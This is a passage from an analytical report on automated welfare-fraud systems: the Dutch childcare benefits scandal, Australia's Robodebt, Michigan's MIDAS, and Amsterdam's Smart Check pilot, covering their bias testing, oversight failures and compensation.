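Political pressure made a strict system harsher. In spring 2013, Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. Weekers promised tougher checks and told parliament that these could affect honest people, for instance by making them wait longer. His ministry gave Toeslagen €25 million for extra supervision, on condition that it earn the money back every year by reducing unjustified payments. The division's managers worked to that target until 2019. Amnesty International argues that the target encouraged officials to seize as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

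The tax authority also set up a team, called CAF, to find people who organised large-scale fraud. The team often investigated nurseries and childminding agencies. When it suspected one, Toeslagen could stop payments to all the parents who used it before examining any individual claim. Senior officials described the approach as "80 percent wrong, 20 percent right", meaning they expected about a fifth of the parents to be innocent. The Tweede Kamer committee found no data behind the ratio. In 2015, the same officials noted that they should tell ministers about the "dilemma", but the item eventually disappeared from their list of actions, and nothing in the documents shows that they told ministers.

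The team's weekly reports suggest that its staff doubted that parents were acting in good faith or could prove their claims. In the CAF 11 case, investigators concluded that the childcare provider had not committed fraud, but Toeslagen pursued the parents anyway.

### The warnings

The Tweede Kamer committee and Amnesty International record many warnings, most of them from officials or public bodies.

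| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | Officials told the social affairs minister, Asscher, that full repayment was a very heavy penalty for parents who hadn't known the rules | The all-or-nothing approach continued |
| December 2013 and June 2014 | Parents, and people writing for them, sent Asscher letters about high repayments | He did not learn how many parents faced such demands |
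| Late 2014 | Tax officials told Weekers's successor, Wiebes, that the approach could cause parents serious financial problems, and proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution | Social affairs officials did not support a change, and Wiebes forgot to take it up with Asscher |
| 2016 and 2017 | Four advisory bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble | Ministers took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem |
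| March 2017 | Toeslagen's technical coordinator, whose job concerned the correct application of the law, wrote a memo to its managers about its mistakes and argued for compensation | Nobody told Wiebes |
| 9 August 2017 | The national ombudsman reported on the treatment of 232 families in the CAF 11 case | In September, Wiebes told parliament there was no sign that parents had suffered unnecessary harm |

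The ombudsman had found that the tax authority treated the families too harshly and handled their objections far too slowly. Wiebes, under oath three years later, called his answer to parliament "idiotic". His successor, Snel, at first thought CAF 11 was an isolated case. Toeslagen had stopped the parents' payments as a group, but those who could show they had been entitled to the benefit might receive an apology and apply individually for damages. In June 2019, Snel realised that officials had wrongly treated these parents as potential fraudsters. Forced collection in similar cases continued until November, when parliament pressed him to pause it.

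Disbelief of parents can't fully explain this record. Ministers had little reason to doubt their own officials' honesty, yet the tax officials' 2014 proposal was not adopted. The committee's explanations include the court's support for existing practice, the division of responsibility between two ministries, and fear of the financial, legal and publicity consequences. In *The Digital Welfare State*, a 2026 dissertation on welfare in Rotterdam, Kersing observes that benefit recipients' experiences of such systems typically become known only after critical reports or scandals.

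A complaint about nationality was more successful, though it took years. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. In April 2017, the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received a tip about this. The tax authority replied in July that it had no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019, Toeslagen's director conceded that the first statement was incorrect and the second not entirely complete. The model was using citizenship as an indicator when the tax authority wrote that reply. Parents had asked for explanations for years, but the data protection authority could demand documents, interview staff and inspect the computer systems.

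### Recognition and compensation

In December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax authority had wrongly accused of fraud, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. By June 2021, about 42,000 parents had come forward as victims and 19,000 had received €30,000, or more if their losses were greater. These are early figures, and coming forward did not mean being officially recognised as a victim. Amnesty International reported that disagreements between authorities, changing political demands and a complicated procedure were delaying payments, and that some parents would have to wait years. It also objected that the scheme offered no effective redress for discrimination.

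The dispute over profiling was still going on in May 2026, when a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risked discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*. Amsterdam had meanwhile tried to build a fairer model for welfare fraud and had consulted benefit recipients about it.

### How much the model caused

The model selected some families and delayed their payments, and it was more likely to select people who weren't Dutch. It was not responsible for turning a missing signature into a debt of €11,520, refusing to say which document was missing, or deciding that a parent who owed €3,000 had acted intentionally. An official could have done all of that to families whose claims were picked at random.

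The model's reach was also limited. If officials had checked 100 of its selections every month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, they would have checked 8,400 claims, whereas 42,000 parents had come forward by mid-2021. The comparison is rough, because Toeslagen may have checked more claims in some months, but it suggests that many parents got into trouble by other routes, such as the CAF investigations. These started from tips by police, health inspectors and others, and according to the tax authority, the CAF team used the model's scores only to add information to a tip. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

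The model and the other causes may have reinforced each other. The model learned from claims that Toeslagen had classed as incorrect, so a strict or prejudiced official could have affected later selections as well as the claim being decided. We infer this from the model's design and don't know how large the effect was.

### Prejudice or a harsh rule

There is good evidence of prejudice at the tax authority. Civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". In 2014, after a tip about false tax deductions involving 120 to 150 people, Toeslagen retrieved data on all 6,047 childcare benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. The official involved later said the suspicion was that somebody was exploiting these people, which makes it even harder to justify searching everyone who shared their nationality. According to Nextens, a nursery in Almere complained that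 half of its parents had lost the benefit and that almost all of them were of foreign origin. The cabinet eventually admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to face investigation.

Most of this evidence concerns whom officials chose to investigate, but testimonial injustice requires that they gave a parent's account less credibility because of prejudice. The CAF team's weekly reports come closest to showing this, since they show that officials expected parents to be dishonest before reading their evidence. That expectation was partly about the nursery a family used, which is not obviously a prejudice about the kind of people they were. It would be one if officials were also quicker to suspect nurseries with many foreign parents, or trusted those parents' papers less. The remark about Antilleans makes this plausible, but proving it would require comparing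 how officials treated similar papers from Dutch and foreign parents. However, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens read the minutes of the meetings in which Toeslagen chose its next steps in fraud cases from March 2018 to April 2019, and found no sign that nationality had influenced those choices.

The all-or-nothing rule could harm parents even when officials were not prejudiced. An official could have believed everything the mother in our example said about the missing €180 and still demanded €11,520, and until October 2019 a judge who believed her would probably have upheld the demand. It is harder to say whether the automatic label of intent reflected prejudice. Toeslagen judged her honesty without listening to her, but it used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests faster and applied it to Dutch and foreign parents alike. Less prejudiced officials would have helped families whose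 papers Toeslagen read with suspicion, but a parent who really had missed a payment needed a different rule.

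## Automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

Dutch officials opened the files that their computer selected, but in the Australian and Michigan schemes, the government usually demanded money without an official examining the file first. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, claimed back welfare benefits from 2015 to 2019. Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MIDAS, made automatic findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Both governments wrote to people before deciding against them, so in theory each person had a chance to explain.

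### How Robodebt found a debt

Australians on benefits reported their fortnightly earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), and the law required DHS to base each payment on actual earnings in that fortnight. DHS had compared these reports with tax records for years. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reproduces much of the overview from the official inquiry's report, a mismatch used to prompt an investigation. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific pay information. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment.

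Robodebt replaced most of this work with a calculation, which the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes. The computer took a person's yearly income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the averaged figure was higher, DHS invited the person to show that they had not under-reported their earnings. If they could not, DHS demanded repayment and could also add a 10 percent penalty, which it called a "recovery fee".

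Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits earn different amounts from one fortnight to the next. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that students' earnings are especially likely to vary because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

Suppose a woman works in a hotel from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. The job then ends, and from January to June she earns nothing, claims benefits and truthfully declares zero income every fortnight. Assume a simplified benefit of $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. She correctly receives $500 in each of the 13 fortnights from January to June.

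Her employer reports to the tax office that it paid her $26,000 and employed her for the whole year. The computer divides $26,000 by 26 and uses the result, $1,000, as her income for every fortnight.

| Each fortnight from January to June | What happened | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

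Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment is $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty. She received $6,500 in benefits, so the government is demanding almost as much as it paid her while she had no income. If her employer had given the right dates, the computer would have put all her earnings in the months before she claimed, and there would have been no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year.

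Replying to DHS might not have helped her. In its first letter, DHS asked people to confirm their employer's name and total earnings. Both were correct, so an honest person would naturally confirm them. DHS did not warn people that it would then average the total and use that average against them.

### Who had to find the payslips

Under the old procedure, DHS had to look for evidence of a debt, and a recipient whose employer had gone out of business did not automatically owe anything. Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients, so a missing payslip counted against them. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but the demands went back about five years. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that DHS had legal powers to obtain these documents itself.

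People also struggled to reach anybody who could help. DHS left the compliance division's telephone number out of its letters to force people to respond online, and told compliance officers to send callers back to the website. It had not tested the online screens with users, and the system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared.

The government wanted more savings than the old reviews could deliver. Its first plan covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken about 43 years to review at 20,000 a year. From September 2016, DHS sent 20,000 notices a week. The plan assumed that there was plenty of money left to recover, although staff had already reviewed the most promising files from the years it covered, and a discrepancy did not necessarily mean an overpayment.

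Putting a person back in the process would not have been enough to fix the scheme. In 2015, DHS staff handled the cases in a pilot and a manual version of the scheme, but they still relied on the tax figure when a recipient did not reply. The old reviews had protected people because an officer had to look for better evidence, which the manual version no longer required.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

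MIDAS had a similar problem with dates. Michigan employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed unemployment benefits for particular weeks. A person who worked in January and claimed in March could have wages and benefits in the same quarter without doing anything wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency acknowledged in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it later discovered some claimants had not earned the reported wages during the weeks they claimed for.

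According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also point to a major fault in importing data, which meant the $47 million system often accused people without all the information it needed.

Claimants who never saw MIDAS's automated questionnaire could not correct such mistakes before the system ruled against them. A finding of fraud brought a penalty and was also an accusation of dishonesty. In most of the cases it later reversed, the agency concluded that the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records can show an overpayment, but not whether the claimant lied or misunderstood a form, so the agency needed to hear from the claimant to find out.

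### What silence proved

Silence is evidence of a debt only if people with a good explanation would probably have replied. Some people presumably ignored the letters because they had no good explanation, and neither government could wait indefinitely for a reply. But DHS had reason to doubt that people with a good explanation would reply even before it launched the online system, because only about 40 percent of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. It wrote to former recipients at the postal address or online account it had on record, although many had stopped using them. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

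The department's figures show that by 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system. They included people who had confirmed their yearly earnings as well as people who had not replied. Averaging was therefore the usual method, although DHS later defended it as a last resort.

DHS also treated the missing explanation as a sign of wrongdoing. To charge the 10 percent penalty, it had to establish that a recipient had broken the law by failing to report income. Internal legal advice seems to have rested on the assumption that an averaged debt was enough to show this, which the inquiry called "an extraordinary assumption". The hotel worker would have been given a debt because she couldn't find a payslip, and then charged a penalty on the basis of that debt. She had already given evidence in 13 fortnightly declarations,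 so her case differs somewhat from the obviation of testimony that happens when an agency never asks.

In Michigan, people could also lose their chance to appeal if they did not read a letter. The Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given proper notice to people it accused of fraud, so they could not appeal in time.

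### What the Michigan error rates show

The error rates cited earlier with *Humans in the Loop*, 93 percent for MIDAS alone and 44 percent with human involvement, come from two different reviews. The 93 percent comes from a review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying numbers. The 44 percent comes from the agency's final review in August 2017, which also found an error rate below 93 percent for MIDAS alone.

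| Review and type of finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Partial review, 2016: computer alone | 22,427 | 93% (20,965 cases) |
| Final review, 2017: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, 2017: computer, then investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 85 and 44 percent. Across both groups, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70 percent, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

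The figures don't show that investigators halved the error rate, because the review covered only people whom the agency had penalised for fraud and so left out anyone an investigator had cleared. Investigators may have caught most of the computer's errors. If the computer wrongly accused 85 of 100 people, as in the first group, and investigators cleared 73 of those 85 and nobody else, 27 fraud findings would remain, of which 12, or 44 percent, would be wrong. But the review would have found the same error rate if investigators had cleared nobody and the agency had sent them stronger cases, in which only 44 of every 100 accusations were wrong to begin with.

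The review was also limited because it left out 4,955 cases that people had already resolved through appeals, and because the agency was reviewing its own decisions. Its staff may have been more reluctant to overturn a colleague's finding than a computer's. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the second group as having "some level of staff involvement", which could mean anything from a proper investigation to a signature.

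The figures do support the more modest conclusion that the automatic findings were far too unreliable to justify taking anyone's money, whatever the investigators achieved. Investigators were also involved in almost 10,000 findings that the agency later reversed, so it was not enough for Michigan to promise, as it did after August 2015, that only trained staff would decide on fraud. What those staff did to find out the facts also mattered. Across all types of case, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. The agency explained that people often presented facts at a hearing that it had not received before. People who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't, but this is some evidence that a hearing could supply facts missing from the file.

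### Warnings from staff and outsiders

The government had little reason to dismiss some of Robodebt's critics. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month said that no new legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

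Staff who worked on the cases saw the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, told the inquiry that officers had previously used averaging sparingly and checked discrepancies themselves, the Canberra Times reports. In February 2017, she emailed Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, about a "very dramatic change" in how the department calculated debts because she was worried that Campbell was being misled, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The inquiry concluded that Taylor was "absolutely correct" and that the department had not listened, the Goulburn Post reports.

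Another long-serving employee went to a journalist in January 2017. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the employee's complaint that staff could not check the computer's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already provided. Less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, dictated comments for the journalist that did not address incorrect debts. The official media response called the claims "incorrect", but the department introduced a manual check, which the inquiry took as confirmation that some of the concerns were valid.

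DHS had not consulted any outside welfare group when it designed the scheme. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, wrote to Tudge about the inaccurate averages, the penalties, the missing payslips and the lack of help from staff. By then, recipients were telling their stories in the press. The government responded by attacking its critics. The inquiry found that Tudge's use of information about recipients in the media was an abuse of power that discouraged criticism and undermined the credibility of complaints.

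The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn benefits decisions, had more authority than any recipient or caseworker. Terry Carney, who had worked there as a member for almost 40 years, repeatedly ruled that the debts had no legal force and that recipients were not responsible for supplying payslips to avoid a debt. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), he told the inquiry that DHS usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but never appealed a ruling that a Robodebt was unlawful.

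An appeal would have taken the case to the tribunal's second tier and made it public. DHS instead rejected the tribunal's reasoning and kept averaging, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains. A recipient could therefore win without affecting anyone else's debt. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

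The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began his own inquiry in early 2017. The Department of Social Services gave his office new legal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, but withheld the 2014 warning. When the office pressed for earlier advice, the department handed it over and said DHS had since changed the scheme to let people correct the tax figures. This was untrue, because the scheme had always included that step. The department was describing a demand that recipients disprove their debts as if it were a safeguard for them. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the law permitted the scheme, which continued for more than two years afterwards.

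### Findings and settlements

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry set up after a change of government, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report and described dishonesty as well as incompetence by officials. The New Daily (2024) reports that the public service commissioner later found that Campbell had breached her duties 12 times, including by not responding adequately to public criticism and whistleblowers.

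The inquiry also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in 2026 found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at DHS, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

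The government stopped relying solely on averaging in late 2019, after its most senior legal adviser warned that parts of the process were unlawful. Recipients had begun a class action that November. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) records that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government cancelled the debts, repaid the money and agreed to a further settlement of about A$112 million, which the Federal Court approved in 2021.

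The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. These supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled again, so no court decided that claim. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved up to A$548.5 million more, with A$475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs.

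Michigan promised to refund more than $20.8 million after its final review. It had settled a federal lawsuit in February 2017. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agreement formally adopted the practices introduced after automatic findings ended. Bridge Michigan later reported that the agency had awarded a $78 million contract to replace MIDAS.

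Under the Australian settlement, anyone who made repayments on an unlawful debt can choose a fixed A$1,750 without proving a loss, but larger awards depend on evidence, so some people still have to find old records. One claimant objected that people in severe hardship at the time had often been unable to see a doctor or keep records, and so could not easily prove now what the debt had done to them. Beach held that the arrangement was fair overall, partly because it offers both a quick payment and an individual assessment. People receive nothing if DHS calculated their debt from income details they supplied in answer to a Robodebt letter, because DHS had not averaged their income.

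## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and its panel of benefit recipients

Amsterdam took precautions missing from the schemes in Australia and Michigan and at the Dutch tax authority. Before letting a model screen live welfare applications, the city tested it for bias, compared it with its own caseworkers and consulted a panel of benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the panel advised the city to stop. The city carried on for another 20 months, then gave up after a live pilot failed to show that the model was fair.

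### How Smart Check selected applications

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to the enforcement department if it seems doubtful. Investigators there may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and her payment may be delayed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint report by several newsrooms, cites Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, who said that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In those cases, he said, the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

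In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Slimme Check, or Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and have a larger share of investigations find errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing debt as the main aim, since people who receive too much have to pay it back.

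The model used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff could see what raised a score. The city referred anyone who scored above 0.56 to the enforcement department.

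The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two problems with this data. Investigators had labelled more than half of the cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The label was also open to subjective interpretation, as the city admitted, so the model could learn investigators' prejudices along with their expertise.

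Officials reviewed each flagged application before it could be refused. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in its Algorithm Register, sets out three steps. An enforcement official first checked whether the application needed investigating. If it did, a colleague investigated and gave an opinion, and an official in the income department then made the decision. Only the official who checked the flag could spare the applicant an investigation. Income staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged.

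The city said the system showed which data had led to a flag. If so, its officials had more information than those at the tax authority, who couldn't see why the computer had selected a family. The city also wrote instructions to discourage officials from trusting the model too much, and trained them to use its information. But it is unclear from the register whether the official checking a flag saw the score, the reasons for it or just the label. An official who saw only the label would have had little basis for judging whether the flag was justified.

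### The Participation Council's advice

The Participation Council advised the city on work and welfare policy. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, and could give advice unprompted. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s. She said of Smart Check, "We distrusted it from the start."

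City staff first presented the project to the Council in autumn 2021. They explained its purpose, the data, the bias analysis and the effect on staff's work, then answered questions, according to *Slimme Check* (Goelzer, 2024), an account published by the research platform Openresearch.amsterdam. After two more meetings, the Council advised in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued".

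The panel objected for three main reasons. It considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory. It said the city was using personal data in algorithms without transparency or democratic control. It also thought processing everybody's data was disproportionate, because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The city's figures help assess the proportionality objection. If caseworkers flagged about 7 of every 100 applicants and more than half of the investigations found nothing, roughly four in 100 faced a needless investigation. Smart Check would have scored all 100 to spare some of those four, and perhaps to find errors that caseworkers had missed. The city could reply that caseworkers already read all 100 applications and that the model used data the city already held. A bias test can't determine whether the benefit justified a new use of those data, because that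 is a question of values.

In response to the Council's advice, the developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate, used fewer variables than they had first considered, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. They did not accept the advice to stop, and the Council took no further part in the project.

Others approved the model, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Bodaar believed the city had learned from earlier scandals and could now check only the people who needed checking. He had reason to see this as progress, because until 2007 the department visited every applicant at home.

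Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have supported Smart Check. "There was too much emotion in that group," he told the reporters, adding that members were afraid of another scandal. He had joined the team after the Council stopped taking part. Fear of a scandal might explain the members' suspicion, but it isn't a reason to reject their argument about proportionality.

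The objection about democratic control also had little effect. The city planned to start the pilot in March 2023, and elected councillors only learned about it that month. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party councillor, thought it was clear that the city was informing them rather than asking them to vote.

### Four definitions of fairness

To test the model, the city had to decide what would count as unfair. Each measure it considered starts by sorting applications into four types. A true positive (TP) is a flagged application that needed investigating, and a false positive (FP) is a flagged application that did not. A true negative (TN) is an unflagged application that did not need investigating, and a false negative (FN) is an unflagged application that did. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' results for the city's original model.

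| Measure | Formula | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity: how much of the group does the model flag? | (TP + FP) / whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate: how many of the flags are wrong? | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share: how much of the group does the model wrongly flag? | FP / whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
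| False positive rate: how many of those who need no investigation does it flag anyway? | FP / (TN + FP) | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Three of the measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate shows the reverse, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The measures can disagree because the two groups differed in how often investigators thought an application needed a closer look. The figures in the table imply rates of about 47 percent for Dutch applications and 60 percent for the others.

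The city chose to equalise the false positive share, so that no group would face more than its fair share of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. This choice was reasonable given the harm an investigation can do, but equalising one measure can widen the gap in the other. Suppose the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.7 percent, and the model had still found as many real errors among them. Only about 28 percent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants would then have been wrong, compared with almost 40 percent of those on Dutch applicants, nearly doubling the gap in the false discovery rate.

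All four measures also depend on the investigators' verdicts being correct. If investigators found fault more readily with migrants' paperwork, they would record fewer wrongful flags against migrants, and the model would look fairer to migrants than it was. Investigators who trusted the model's flags too much would also record too few wrongful flags. More statistical testing of the same verdicts could not reveal either problem.

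### From the first test to the live pilot

In the model's first realistic test, the city ran it on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

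The city ran the same bias check on its caseworkers, which governments rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, that is, changing how much each past case influenced the model. Among cases that had needed investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the opposite among cases that had not needed it. The retrained model therefore learned a weaker link between suspicion and characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

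The correction almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, so the bias against men remained. Lighthouse Reports later found that the correction had widened a gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

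Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model that is fair to migrants as a whole might still be unfair to migrant women, and that correcting this might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The city could keep testing smaller groups, but with fewer people in each, it would be harder to distinguish bias from chance.

In the pilot, from spring to late summer 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. This time the model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people for investigation than the old process had, but the chance that an investigation was warranted barely changed.

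Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to training data that contained far more suspicious cases than ordinary applications do. This meant a threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. In a hypothetical example, if it wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the 22 percent difference could easily be due to chance. The same percentage difference would be much harder to dismiss if the model had wrongly flagged 240 of the men and 293 of the women.

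Openresearch.amsterdam and Lighthouse Reports published conflicting accounts of the pilot. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of bias are compatible if the numbers were small, but the accounts of the model's performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports' version seems more reliable because it published the underlying figures, though those figures call for some caution. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the tests and returned the totals, and they could not exactly reproduce some of their earlier results.

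It is also unclear what the city compared the model with. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model completely replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications. If caseworkers did not screen those applications, any comparison must use their results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

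### The decision to stop

De Koning acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted more time to refine it, perhaps a year. De Zwart disagreed, and in early November 2023 he advised the city and its councillors to end the project. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be useful or necessary enough to justify the risk.

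Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot," because, he said, the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model that turned out to be very biased: "There would have been parties who would have rightly criticized me about that." Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also mentions growing political pressure.

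Councillors discussed the final evaluation in early 2024 and held a technical session on the model in March. On 17 April they agreed with the alderman not to extend the pilot or develop Smart Check further. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council no longer existed by then. On 24 January the city council had repealed the ordinance that established it because an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until a new system was ready, the city would consult organisations representing benefit recipients without an ordinance. The panel could therefore take no part in the final vote on Smart Check, which it had opposed two years earlier. There is no evidence that its advice on the project led to its abolition.

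### Did consultation and testing work?

There is a good case that the oversight worked and the pilot served its purpose. The panel's objections improved the model, tests revealed bias that the developers had not expected, and the city responded to the bad results by stopping before the model became a permanent part of its welfare system. Openresearch.amsterdam calls citizen participation "crucial" to the development phase and notes that the city council's later concerns reflected those of the panel. The model affected very few people compared with the childcare benefits scandal.

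A less favourable reading is that the panel was right early on, but the city believed only the statistics. The order of events partly supports this. The city acted on the Council's criticism where it could fix the problem by deleting a variable, but not on the criticism of the project itself. The developers knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they couldn't correct its bias. No similar condition seems to have applied to proportionality or democratic control. When the alderman finally stopped the project, he gave the risk of discrimination as his reason.

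It is less clear what the panel was right about. Van der Vliet said the group had opposed the pilot partly because the system might discriminate, and the results support that concern. But the Council's written example was age, which the city removed, and the pilot's measured bias was against women and Dutch nationals. The Council's argument about fundamental rights didn't depend on how the pilot performed, so the disappointing results don't prove it correct.

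The two readings differ on what would have happened if the model had passed. On the favourable reading, the city would still have had to answer the Council's remaining objections before expanding the system. On the other, good bias figures would have been enough. The city's records from before the results came in could help decide between them. A reasoned reply to the March 2022 advice, or a plan to let the Council or elected councillors judge proportionality after the pilot, would support the view that consultation worked. Plans that made expansion depend only on accuracy and bias would count against it.

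De Zwart recommended stopping, much as the Council had, and the alderman acted within weeks of receiving his advice. The city may have given an expert more credibility than benefit recipients, but de Zwart also made his recommendation after the pilot had ended. Internal notes showing who cited which advice in November 2023 would help separate the influence of his standing from that of the pilot's results.

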